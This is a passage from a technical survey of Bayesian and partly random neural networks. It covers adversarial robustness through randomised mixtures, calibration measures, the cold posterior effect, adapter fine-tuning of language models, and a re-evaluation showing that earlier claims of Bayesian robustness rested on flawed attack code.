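Another argument for full randomness is that Bayes' rule requires a distribution over every unknown, including all the weights. Sharma and colleagues answer that this justifies the method only if the approximation is close to the true posterior. To check, they took the HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues had computed on 512 chips and compared three separate chains. All three made the same prediction on 90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but on less than 60% of images with some kinds of artificial corruption. When Sharma and colleagues instead resampled a single chain to imitate separate ones, agreement stayed above 94%. The disagreement therefore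 arose because each chain had explored only part of the posterior, not because there were too few draws.

They then compared partly and fully random networks under four methods of inference.

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC).** On about 50 data points, a small network with random weights only in its first hidden layer matched a fully random one in representing the uncertainty between groups of points, and trained about seven times faster. A second experiment, on standard regression data sets, applied HMC only to the largest weights of a trained network. Randomising more weights helped at first, but the benefit then levelled off. When test inputs came from a gap in the training data, randomising more weights eventually made predictions worse.

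**Laplace approximation.** On CIFAR-10, a network with random first and last layers slightly outperformed a fully random one, with 900 times fewer random weights.

With SWAG, randomising the first layer and the block after it gave consistently better results than randomising the whole network. But the fully random network still did better than the fixed one, especially on heavily corrupted images.

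**Mean-field variational inference.** The fully random network did worse than the fixed one on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The log loss in the table is the average of −ln p for the correct class, so lower is better:

| Random part | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 0.187 | 79.3% | 0.862 |
| All weights | 94.7% | 0.214 | 77.7% | 0.944 |
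| First layer | 95.7% | 0.187 | 79.5% | 0.861 |
| Last layer | 95.6% | 0.189 | 78.9% | 0.933 |
| Last block and last layer | 95.6% | 0.168 | 79.0% | 0.834 |

The differences between the fixed network and the one with a random first layer are too small to mean much, but the lower log loss in the bottom row is a clearer gain. These tests give good reason not to randomise everything, but they don't show that fixed weights are enough. Sharma and colleagues didn't tune the partly random networks in the variational test, so the table may understate how well those networks can perform. But the best part to randomise differed between methods, so a designer would have to find it by trial and error.

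### When a mixture helps against attack

On unaltered inputs, randomness can't lower the best achievable error rate. A random classifier's error rate is the average of the error rates of the classifiers it chooses from, so at least one of them does as well on its own. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues note this in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) and give an example in which randomness does lower the best achievable error rate under attack.

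In one example, half the inputs are at 0 and belong to class B. The rest are split evenly between −1 and 1 and belong to class A. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier answers A only below −0.5, and another only above 0.5. Against either one alone, the attacker can cause an error on every input. If each classifier answers half the queries, the attacker has to guess which way to push the inputs at 0 and is wrong half the time. The error rate under attack therefore falls from 100% to 75%.

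Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let the risk of a classifier be its error rate under the worst permitted attack, and divide the inputs into five groups:

- On a share P, the attacker can fool either classifier, but never both with the same perturbation.
- On a share Q, one perturbation fools both.
- On a share S₁, the attacker can fool only the first classifier.
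- On a share S₂, the attacker can fool only the second.
- On the rest, the attacker can fool neither.

The two risks are η₁ = P + Q + S₁ and η₂ = P + Q + S₂. If each classifier answers half the queries, the attacker succeeds half the time on P, S₁ and S₂ and always on Q. The risk of the equal mixture is therefore:

P/2 + Q + S₁/2 + S₂/2 = ½(η₁ + η₂ − P)

If the second classifier has the lower risk, the mixture beats it when ½(η₁ + η₂ − P) < η₂, which simplifies to P > η₁ − η₂. With risks of 0.50 and 0.46 and P = 0.10, the mixture's risk is 0.43. If P were 0.03, the mixture's risk would be 0.465, and the defender would do better to use the second classifier alone.

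Unequal mixtures don't help. As the defender moves queries from one classifier to the other, the risk changes linearly except for a bend at the equal split, so the lowest risk is always either at the equal split or where one classifier handles every query. In the first example, using the second classifier for 80% of queries gives a risk of 0.448.

This helps to explain why the unequal mixture of Pinot and colleagues failed. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that Pinot's method produces a second network with a risk of 1, because an attacker can fool it on every input. If the first network's risk is 0.58, P would have to exceed 0.42 for any mixture to help. Such a large share is unlikely, because perturbations that fool one network often fool another.

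For more than two classifiers, let η₁, η₂, η₃, … be their risks, from lowest to highest. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that no mixture can have a risk below the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on. A mixture of four classifiers, each with a risk of 0.51, could in theory reach 0.13, but actual gains are much smaller. Their method, BARRE, trains each new network on attacks against the current mixture. On CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 48.7% for a single ResNet-18 (a common image network) to 52.1% for a mixture of four, a risk of 0.48.

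A fixed ensemble that adds up the scores of four networks matched the random mixture's accuracy under attack (about 52.1%) and did better on unaltered images (85.1% against 83.5%). In this comparison, randomness saved computation, since the mixture runs one network per query instead of four, but it didn't add robustness. However, the mixture's risk is guaranteed never to be higher than that of its worst member, whereas adding up scores can in principle produce a classifier that is easier to attack than any of its members.

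### A fixed match for any two-class random network

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues extend the condition to any distribution of classifiers, including noise on the weights. For each input, they define a gap: the share of draws that an attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest share that a single perturbation fools. The risk of the random classifier is the average risk of its draws minus the average gap. In the one-weight network the gap is always zero, because lowering x far enough to fool the most resistant vulnerable draw also fools every other vulnerable draw. So no distribution of the weight can have a lower risk than the best fixed weight.

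Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for two classes, some fixed classifier is at least as robust as the random one, even when the gap is positive. Let h(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn classifier outputs A for input x. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 defines a fixed classifier that outputs A when h(x) > t and B otherwise.

1. Take an input of class B. The attacker's best move raises h to some maximum, say 0.3, so the random classifier is wrong 30% of the time.
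2. The same move fools the fixed classifiers with thresholds below 0.3 and no others. These make up 30% of all thresholds.
3. For an input of class A, the attacker lowers h instead, and the two percentages match in the same way.
4. The risk of the random classifier therefore equals the average risk over all thresholds. At least one threshold must do as well as the average.

(The equality in step 4 holds for mixtures of finitely many classifiers and for noise with a probability density. In other cases the random classifier can only be worse.)

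In the example of Meunier and colleagues, h is 0.5 in the two outer regions and 0 in the middle. With a threshold below 0.5, the fixed classifier answers A in both outer regions, and the attacker can fool it on every input. With a threshold of 0.5 or above, it always answers B and is wrong on half the inputs whatever the attacker does. The mixture's risk is the average of 100% and 50%, which is 75%, while the better fixed classifier has a risk of 50%.

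For random weights, the threshold classifier is the averaged prediction with an adjustable cut-off in place of 50%. For noise on the input, it is randomised smoothing with an adjustable cut-off. The result is thus a reason to average predictions rather than use a single draw, but computing h accurately may take many runs of the network. The fixed classifier may also be of a type that the designer didn't consider. In the example, it always answers B, which neither of the two original classifiers does.

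More fundamentally, the proof fails with three or more classes. Suppose three equally common inputs of different classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and the attacker can move each by up to 1. The attacker can then move any two of them to the midpoint between them. A fixed classifier has to give each midpoint one label, so it can protect at most one of the three corners, and its risk is at least two thirds. A random classifier can toss a coin at each midpoint to choose between the two nearest classes, which gives a risk of one half. This example can't arise with two classes, because at least two of the three corners would share a label.

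Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study such cases in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*. They construct several data distributions on which randomising substantially lowers the best achievable risk, and identify three conditions that the data must meet for randomising to help at all. This is the best theoretical reply to the sceptics, although it leaves open whether real image data have the necessary structure.

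### Fixing the draws in advance

As the first section mentioned, a majority vote over draws fixed in advance can replace a random classifier. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues prove how many draws, t, are enough:

t = (100/η²) · log(|A|/δ)

Here |A| is the number of altered versions of an input that the attacker can choose from, δ is a small probability of failure, and η is a safety margin. An input is fragile if the attacker can make the random classifier misclassify it with probability ½ − η or more. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fixed vote's error under attack is at most δ plus the share of inputs that are fragile.

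If an input isn't fragile, the chance that a majority of t independent draws is wrong on a given altered version of it falls exponentially as t grows. The chance that the attacker finds even one version that fools the vote is at most the sum of these chances over all |A| versions. To keep that sum small, t only has to grow with the logarithm of |A|.

The guarantee allows the fixed vote to have a higher error rate than the random classifier. If the random classifier has an error rate of 10% under attack and η is 0.1, up to 25% of inputs could be fragile, so the fixed vote's error rate could be more than twice as high. It could also be lower, since the vote removes occasional errors on inputs that aren't fragile.

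The number of draws is also impractical. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and with a limit of 8/255, each can take up to 17 values. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 87 million draws. Ahmadi and colleagues prove a similar result for certificates, in which the median of many fixed radii replaces a random radius.

An earlier defence by Dong and Xu replaces some of a network's filters with random ones and draws new filters for each query. Ahmadi and colleagues trained 11 networks, each with its own permanent set of random filters, and took their majority vote. On CIFAR-10, the vote classified 63.0% of images correctly under the PGD attack, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws in Dong and Xu's defence. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, the figures were 67.0% and 65.9%.

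This comparison has two weaknesses. The fixed version had 11 separately trained networks and the original had one, so the gain may come from the ensemble rather than from fixing the filters. Both versions also did better under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. This suggests the attacks missed the worst perturbations, so the true robust accuracy of both may be lower.

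### A certificate without noise

Fixed weights can also have certificates. The Lipschitz rule in the first section divides the margin by 2L, where L limits how fast each class score can change. If L instead limits the whole list of scores, measured by its ℓ2 norm, the radius is larger. An input change of length r then moves the list by a distance of at most Lr. The shortest move that closes a margin m lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the runner-up by m/2, which has a length of √(m²/4 + m²/4) = m/√2. The prediction therefore can't change as long as the perturbation is shorter than:

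R = margin / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 0.8 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.57, compared with 0.40 under the earlier rule. Once L is known, a single run of the network gives both the prediction and the radius. Unlike a randomised smoothing certificate, this one does not rely on random samples, so sampling error cannot make it wrong and the classifier never has to abstain for lack of samples.

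It is hard to find a small enough L. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid limit for a network in which each layer feeds the next, but the product grows quickly. Ten layers that can each double a change give L = 1,024, which reduces the radius in the example to about 0.0006, so designers use layers that can't magnify changes. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because its proof assumes nothing about the layers.

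## Whether the uncertainty estimates can be trusted

Supporters of the first view expect random weights to give probabilities that better match how often predictions are correct than fixed weights do. Researchers can't check a single probability, because each image has only one label, so they compare many predictions with their outcomes, here on data that no attacker has altered.

### Measuring calibration

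A network is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. To test this, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions n_b in each bin b out of N in total:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

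Suppose a two-class network makes 100 predictions. It has 90% confidence in 60 of them and gets 48 right (80%). It has 60% confidence in the other 40 and gets 26 right (65%). The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all 100 predictions went into one bin, the average confidence would be 78% and the accuracy 74%, so the ECE would fall to 0.04. A network can also have a perfect ECE and be useless. If two classes are equally common, a network that always assigns each a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated.

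The log loss from the previous section, which is the negative average log-likelihood of the correct labels, doesn't reward that. In the example it is 0.588, but it would be 0.559 if the network reported its true accuracies of 80% and 65%, and 0.693 if it always answered 50%. Log loss is therefore the better overall measure, while the ECE shows how much of the problem is miscalibration.

### Flaws in common approximations

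Some approximations to the posterior can't represent the right uncertainty, however well one trains them.

**Gaps between clusters.** A network trained on data near x = −1 and x = 1, with nothing in between, should have low uncertainty at both ends and higher uncertainty at 0. Three ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can produce this pattern. If the units are ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1), with output weights s, −2s and s, their weighted sum is a tent of height s at 0 that reaches zero at −1 and 1. If s is random with variance 1, the output has variance 1 at 0 and variance 0 at −1 and 1.

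This works only if the three weights vary together, but a mean-field approximation makes them independent. With the same variances as before (1, 4 and 1), the output has a variance of 0 at −1, 1 at 0 and 8 at 1. Changing the weights' variances doesn't help, because each unit adds a multiple of its squared output to the variance. The curve of that squared output never bends downwards, so the variance at 0 can't exceed the average of the variances at −1 and 1. If the variance is low at both clusters, it must also be low between them. Foong and colleagues proved in 2020 that a similar limit applies to networks with one hidden layer when the hidden weights are also random, and to dropout.

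Defenders reply that real networks are deeper. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* notes that Foong and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2020 that deep mean-field networks are expressive. But their proofs let the variance of some weights shrink to zero, which makes the network only partly random. A proof that a good approximation exists also doesn't mean that training will find it.

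Dropout's uncertainty estimate can stay the same however much data the network is trained on. Suppose a network has a single weight and uses it to estimate a constant from N noisy measurements that average 1. Dropout sets the weight to zero 10% of the time. The value that minimises the squared error is 1, so the weight is 1 on 90% of draws and 0 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.3 whatever N is. If the measurement noise has variance 1 and the prior is flat, the true posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 after 100 measurements and 0.01 after 10,000, but dropout gives 0.3 in both cases.

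The usual reply is that the dropout rate is part of the approximation, so one should tune or learn it. Concrete dropout learns it. The loss from switching off a useful weight grows with the number of data points, N, while the penalty for a low dropout rate does not, so the learned rate falls as data accumulate. The objection still applies to the many networks with a hand-chosen rate.

**Wide networks.** Mean-field networks can also have the opposite problem and learn too little from the data. Take a network with M hidden units, (1/√M) Σ vᵢ tanh(wᵢx), and a standard normal prior on every weight. The argument goes as follows:

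1. A distribution identical to the prior has no complexity cost. It fits the data badly, but this misfit, K, is finite and hardly depends on the width.
2. The best mean-field distribution can't have a higher total cost, so its complexity cost is at most K. (This assumes classification, where the misfit can't be negative.)
3. Shifting the mean of one weight by μ costs at least μ²/2. All the squared shifts therefore add up to at most 2K, however many weights there are.
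4. A unit adds nothing to the average output unless the means of both its weights have shifted. Added up over all the units, the average output is at most K|x|/√M.

With K = 100 and x = 1, the limit is 1 for 10,000 units and 0.1 for a million. Coker and colleagues proved a fuller version in 2022, showing that the predictions of very wide networks return to those of the prior.

The proof requires an activation function that is symmetric like tanh. It doesn't cover ReLU units, whose average output is positive even if their hidden weights don't shift. The limit is also very loose. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, K is at least 115,000, and the formula limits the average output to below 1 only with more than 13 billion units. The argument may explain why mean-field networks often underfit, but it doesn't predict when they will.

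People often reduce underfitting by multiplying the complexity cost by a number below 1. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) lists values from 1/2 down to 0.00001 in published work. The resulting distribution over weights no longer approximates the posterior, which raises the question of whether the posterior is worth approximating.

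### The cold posterior effect

One can sharpen a posterior by raising it to the power 1/T and rescaling it:

p_T(θ) ∝ p(θ | D)^(1/T)

T is the temperature, and T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. Setting T = 1/10 has the same effect as including every training example ten times and sharpening the prior to match. For example, it reduces the standard deviation of a Gaussian weight from 0.25 to 0.08.

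Wenzel and colleagues found that such "cold" posteriors predict better than the true posterior. They sampled the weights of a ResNet-20 image classifier with a stochastic-gradient method, making 1,500 passes over CIFAR-10, and averaged 27 draws. At T = 1, the average did worse than a single network with ordinary training, which classified 92.2% of test images correctly. The average improved clearly below T = 0.1 and beat the single network at T = 0.0001. The ECE improved too. For a network that classifies film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

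This is a problem for the Bayesian approach, because the posterior at T = 1 should give the best predictions on average if the prior and the likelihood are right. It did when Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from a small network's own prior. The effect on real data therefore means the sampling, the prior or the likelihood is wrong.

Wenzel and colleagues found little evidence that the sampling was at fault. Their method closely matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on artificial data, and cold posteriors performed best on real data at every batch size they tried. They had more reason to suspect the prior, because a typical network with weights drawn from it assigned most CIFAR-10 images to a few classes. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the advantage of cold posteriors.

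Later work has suggested other causes. Image classifiers usually train on flipped and shifted copies of each image (data augmentation). The copies carry extra information, but the likelihood still counts each image once, so some sharpening may be justified. Curation could have a similar effect. If a data set includes only images on which three people agreed, each label is worth up to three independent votes, but the likelihood counts it as one.

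Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC without data augmentation, found near-optimal predictions at T = 1 and concluded that the cold posterior effect is largely an artefact of augmentation. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, since Wenzel and colleagues saw the effect in a text classifier trained without it. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that each of the three factors can produce the effect on its own. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that curation accounts for only part of the effect, and that priors based on data seem to weaken it in small models but strengthen it in larger ones. Cold posteriors may therefore have different causes in different networks, and anyone using one has to choose T by testing, much as they would recalibrate a network with fixed weights.

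### Nearly exact sampling and shifted images

HMC gives the fairest test of the Bayesian argument because it doesn't assume a shape for the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues used up to 100,000 leapfrog steps per draw on a modified ResNet-20, and also tested a text classifier. On ordinary test data, the HMC average did significantly better than ordinary training and deep ensembles.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) predicted better when its simulation was more accurate. In a 50-iteration trial on CIFAR-10, the log loss was 0.331 at the smallest step size and 0.895 at a step size 50 times larger. Deep ensembles gave predictions closer to HMC's than standard variational inference did, which supports the view that ensembles are approximately Bayesian.

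Izmailov and colleagues also compared the spread of predictions within each chain to the spread across all chains. On ordinary test data, the ratio was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews, so one chain captured most of the variety. But Sharma and colleagues found much weaker agreement on some corrupted images, which suggests that even these samples don't establish what the exact posterior would predict for such images.

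HMC did surprisingly badly on corrupted images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues explain why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), which reports that HMC can do worse than a single network with ordinary training. The simplest case is a pixel that is black in every training image. Its weights always multiply zero during training, so the data contain no information about them and their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training with weight decay instead shrinks these weights towards zero.

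Suppose a unit receives 100 such pixels, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.2, and a corruption raises each pixel from 0 to 0.5. With weights drawn from the posterior, the corruption changes the unit's input by an amount with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. In the network with weight decay, the unit's input hardly changes. Averaging over draws cancels some of this disturbance, but only after it has passed through all the later layers.

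The same thing happens with any combination of inputs that is constant in the training data. If two neighbouring pixels always match, the data can't determine how the network should respond when noise makes them differ.

Bayesians can fairly reply that the posterior is correct, since the data don't determine these weights. This kind of uncertainty is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC was good at that task. The mistake is in the prior, which treats large responses to new patterns as plausible. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs barely vary.

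### Ensembles, recalibration and random weights on shifted data

The simplest alternative is temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained network's scores by one number, without using the posterior. One chooses the number that minimizes log loss on a separate set of labelled examples. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives the first a probability of 88%. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 73%. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so it doesn't affect accuracy.

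Temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every input, so a value that suits ordinary images may be too small for corrupted ones. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested this in the first large comparison on shifted data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that they found recalibration insufficient, while ensembles stayed calibrated.

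More recent results still favour ensembles for images, but they also show that the best method's uncertainty estimates can be untrustworthy. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares a single ResNet-18, dropout, a deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble, which saves memory by sharing most weights between members. The deep ensemble was the most accurate and best calibrated on CIFAR-10 and on its corrupted version. At the strongest level of corruption, however, it classified only 57.5% of images correctly, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average (an ECE of 0.206).

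The ranking of methods can change with the data. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tested predictions of numbers from tabular data. On shifted Californian data, the deep ensemble had the best log loss, but a single network had the best calibration. On unshifted data from the same dataset, the deep ensemble produced very low estimates of epistemic uncertainty and dropout produced much higher ones, although both had learned from the same examples. Epistemic uncertainty thus depends partly on the method, so a threshold that works for one method may not work for another.

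Small training sets make comparisons even less stable. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, trained six methods on 50 random subsets of each size, from one artificial and four real data sets. Their main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution of a number with the value observed, so that lower is better. These are the averages on the artificial data:

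| Method | 30 examples | 50 examples | 200 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.310 | 0.277 | 0.247 | 0.216 |
| Dropout | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.161 | 0.149 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.223 | 0.206 | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| SWAG | 1.399 | 1.287 | 0.190 | 0.175 |

The ensemble was better than dropout with 30 examples and worse from 50 onwards. On building energy efficiency data, dropout was better with 50 examples and the ensemble with 200. On concrete strength data, Zhan and colleagues could not tell which was better even with 500. SWAG did very poorly on the smallest sets, even though the averaged results exclude runs that failed to converge. But dropout and the ensemble both beat the fixed network at every size in the table, so the benefit of averaging was more consistent than the advantage of any one method.

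### Language models

For language models, the evidence comes mostly from fine-tuning with adapters on multiple-choice questions. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* provides the broadest comparison. The table shows its results for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on a set of school science questions:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed adapter | 91.2% | 0.079 | 0.833 |
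| Fixed adapter with temperature scaling | 91.2% | 0.028 | 0.277 |
| Dropout | 91.3% | 0.079 | 0.839 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 91.7% | 0.065 | 0.640 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 91.1% | 0.065 | 0.578 |
| BLoB | 91.7% | 0.030 | 0.258 |
| ScalaBL | 92.2% | 0.036 | 0.264 |
| Laplace approximation | 87.9% | 0.429 | 0.853 |

Temperature scaling nearly matches the best random-weight methods here and needs only one run of the model per prediction, while BLoB and ScalaBL, the two variational methods, need ten. The model could already answer most of the questions correctly before fine-tuning, so a posterior over the adapter had little to represent, and the Bayesian methods mainly corrected the model's confidence.

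Random weights helped more when training data were scarce. With 160 training examples of a two-choice language puzzle, a four-billion-weight model with a fixed adapter was right 68.5% of the time but had a log loss of 3.43. That is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving each answer a 50% probability, because it was so confident in its wrong answers. BLoB reduced the log loss to 0.72. With 10,234 examples, the gap almost closed, with a log loss of 0.47 for the fixed adapter and 0.44 for BLoB.

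Temperature scaling did slightly better than BLoB on the smallest set, with a log loss of 0.68. But it had an unfair advantage, because the benchmark fitted its single parameter, the temperature, on a separate set of 30,164 labelled examples. Someone with only 160 examples would have to set some of them aside for this. The method might still do well, since fitting one number doesn't take thousands of examples, but the benchmark didn't test that.

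The benchmark also added noise to medical scans and asked an image-and-text model yes-or-no questions about them. Accuracy dropped sharply for every method. At the highest noise level, the fixed adapter remained confident in its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, Training-Free Bayesianization and the Laplace approximation were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive, which differs from what Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019. This is one small test, so it doesn't overturn the 2019 result.

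Results for one method can vary widely between studies. The Laplace approximation had by far the worst ECE in the table but the best in *Bayesian-LoRA*, which averages over six question sets with the older Llama-2-7B. Its ECE there was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the paper's own method, which was 1.8 points more accurate. A good result with one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work with another.

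### When the extra computation is worthwhile

Random weights are hard to justify if labelled data are plentiful and future inputs will resemble them. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* itself recommends temperature scaling to people who mainly want a calibrated classifier.

Recalibration is less useful when the order of the uncertainties matters. With two classes, dividing every score by the same number never changes that order, so a network that declines its 20 least certain inputs would decline the same 20 afterwards. With more classes the order can change, but usually not by much. Using several draws of the weights or several networks can change it substantially, because the disagreement between their predictions adds information.

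The clearest benefit for language models came from choosing which examples to label. In this test, the model matched graphs to formulas. It began with ten labelled examples, and in each round the program picked ten more from 1,000 random candidates and retrained the adapter. It picked the examples with the highest epistemic uncertainty for the random-weight methods, and those with the highest entropy for fixed adapters. All the Bayesian methods except the Laplace approximation reached a lower log loss than the fixed adapters, and ScalaBL did especially well. Running a model ten times is worthwhile if each label takes an expert several minutes.

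For image classifiers, a few separately trained networks are usually the safer choice. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) reports that three large networks together classified 82.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 80.7% for one. With temperature scaling, the ensemble could answer for 68% of the photographs while keeping its error rate on those answers at 5%.

Small devices may not be able to run several full networks. Klein tested ensembles that share one network and repeat only the last layer, with a training term that keeps the copies different. They ran faster than every other uncertainty method in his comparison. Li reports that, in a mixture-of-experts model with three billion weights, random routing alone improved calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

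## Whether Bayesian networks resist attack without being trained to

The comparisons in the previous section used unaltered data. Several papers claim that Bayesian neural networks also resist attack, even when trained only on ordinary examples. The claim rests on a theorem about very wide networks and on experiments that seemed to confirm it.

### Why the attacker's gradient could vanish

Suppose each image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, that are equally bright in every training image. A linear classifier computes the score a(x₁ + x₂) + b(x₁ − x₂) and outputs class A if the score is positive. The weight b always multiplies zero during training, like the weights of the always-black pixels in the previous section, so its posterior is the same as its prior.

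An attacker can exploit this. Raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.1 changes the score by 0.2b. If the score was 0.3 and b is −2, it falls to −0.1 and the classifier answers B. In a Bayesian network, however, that prior is symmetric around zero. A draw with b = 2 is just as probable, and its score rises to 0.7. The average score doesn't change. (Weight decay would also protect a fixed classifier here.)

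Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, extend this idea to neural networks with unlimited width and unlimited training data:

1. Assume that realistic inputs lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs. In the example, the surface is the line x₁ = x₂. A fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on this surface, so moving along the surface doesn't change the loss. Any gradient must point straight off it.
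2. For any such network with gradient v at some input, another network gives the same outputs on the surface but has gradient −v. A wide enough network can represent either, since the data don't constrain what happens off the surface.
3. Both networks fit the data equally well. If the prior doesn't favour either, they have the same posterior probability and their gradients cancel in the average.

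The third step has a gap, because the existence of an opposite for each network doesn't prove that the whole posterior balances. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier result as a conjecture and proves it under the stricter assumption that the surface is a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin.

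Their proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide network with independent Gaussian priors on its weights behaves like a Gaussian process. Its average output is a weighted sum over the training inputs xᵢ:

f̄(x) = Σ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The constants cᵢ depend on the training data. For a fully connected network, K depends on x only through the products x·xᵢ and x·x. Suppose x moves a distance t along a unit vector v perpendicular to the subspace. Since v·xᵢ = 0 for every training input, x·xᵢ stays the same, while x·x grows by t², which has zero slope at t = 0. The average output therefore has no gradient in the direction v, however many training examples there are.

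### What the proof leaves out

The proof concerns the gradient at inputs exactly on the surface. A function can have zero slope at one point and still fall sharply a short distance away. In the proof, x·x changes once t is above zero, so the gradient can reappear. Gradient attacks often begin with a small random step, which takes them off the surface.

Real images don't form a linear subspace either, since adding a picture of a 3 to a picture of a 7 doesn't give a digit. One could apply the proof to the smallest subspace that contains all the training images, but it would then cover only changes that no combination of those images can produce, such as brightening a corner pixel that is black in all of them.

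The gradients also cancel only on average. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that the gradients of individual draws don't vanish, so each draw can still be vulnerable. They acknowledge that the result doesn't cover attacks that work without gradients and requires the true posterior, which nobody can compute for a large network. Carbone and colleagues add that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to the limit.

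An attacker may be able to use even a gradient that has nearly vanished. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each component, so a component of 0.000001 has the same effect on the attack as a component of 1. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether Bayesian networks of practical size resist attack.

### The first experiments

Bortolussi and colleagues measured gradients on inputs like those in the example, pairs of equal numbers, which lie on a line. As the networks grew from 16 hidden units to 512, the average gradient off that line fell from 0.056 to 0.013 in Bayesian networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and from 0.434 to 0.123 in networks with fixed weights. The Bayesian networks had much smaller gradients throughout.

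Carbone and colleagues trained Bayesian networks on MNIST with HMC and with mean-field variational inference. They attacked 500 test images, averaging the gradient over 250 draws of the weights and changing each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under a 15-step PGD attack, the HMC network classified 97.0% of the images correctly and the variational network 93.8%.

They also shifted every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, without using a gradient. This reduced the HMC network's accuracy to 85.0%, so its robust accuracy was at most that. Random noise had done more damage than PGD, which Carbone and colleagues took as evidence that the gradient had vanished. As in the test of stochastic activation pruning, it was also a warning sign that the PGD attack may have been faulty.

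The 2022 experiments used a smaller network and included a fixed version for comparison. With the same limit of 0.1, accuracy under PGD was 86.4% for HMC, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for the fixed network. Bayesian networks also did better against ZOO, an attack that estimates the slope by comparing outputs for slightly different inputs.

### Errors in the attacks

Feng and colleagues examined the published code from both papers and found three problems that weakened the attacks.

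**A second softmax.** A Bayesian network applies softmax to its scores before averaging the resulting probabilities. Standard attack software expects raw scores and applies softmax again. With ten classes, this turns a probability of 100% for the true class into 23%. If another class has 100%, it turns the true class's probability of zero into 9%. The loss that the attacker is trying to raise therefore stays between about 1.5 and 2.5, whereas the correct loss ranges from zero to infinity.

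**Numerical overflow.** The networks produced scores too large for the computer to process accurately. If one score exceeds another by 200, softmax gives the lower class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient can then be exactly zero, in which case the attack leaves the image unchanged. This would explain why random noise did more damage than PGD. Rounding could also defeat ZOO, because two outputs that round to the same number give an estimated slope of zero.

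The code averaged the loss gradients of individual draws. The attacker should instead follow the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction, since that prediction decides the answer. An attack on the average loss mostly lowers the true class's probability in draws that are already wrong. Suppose two draws give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. Lowering the second to 0.001 raises the average loss by 1.15 but leaves the averaged probability at about 0.45. Lowering the first to 0.5 raises the average loss by only 0.29 but cuts the averaged probability to about 0.26.

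Feng and colleagues removed the second softmax, attacked the averaged prediction and divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack. They then tested the altered images on the original network. These are the accuracies on MNIST:

| Inference method | Attack | Reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | One step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
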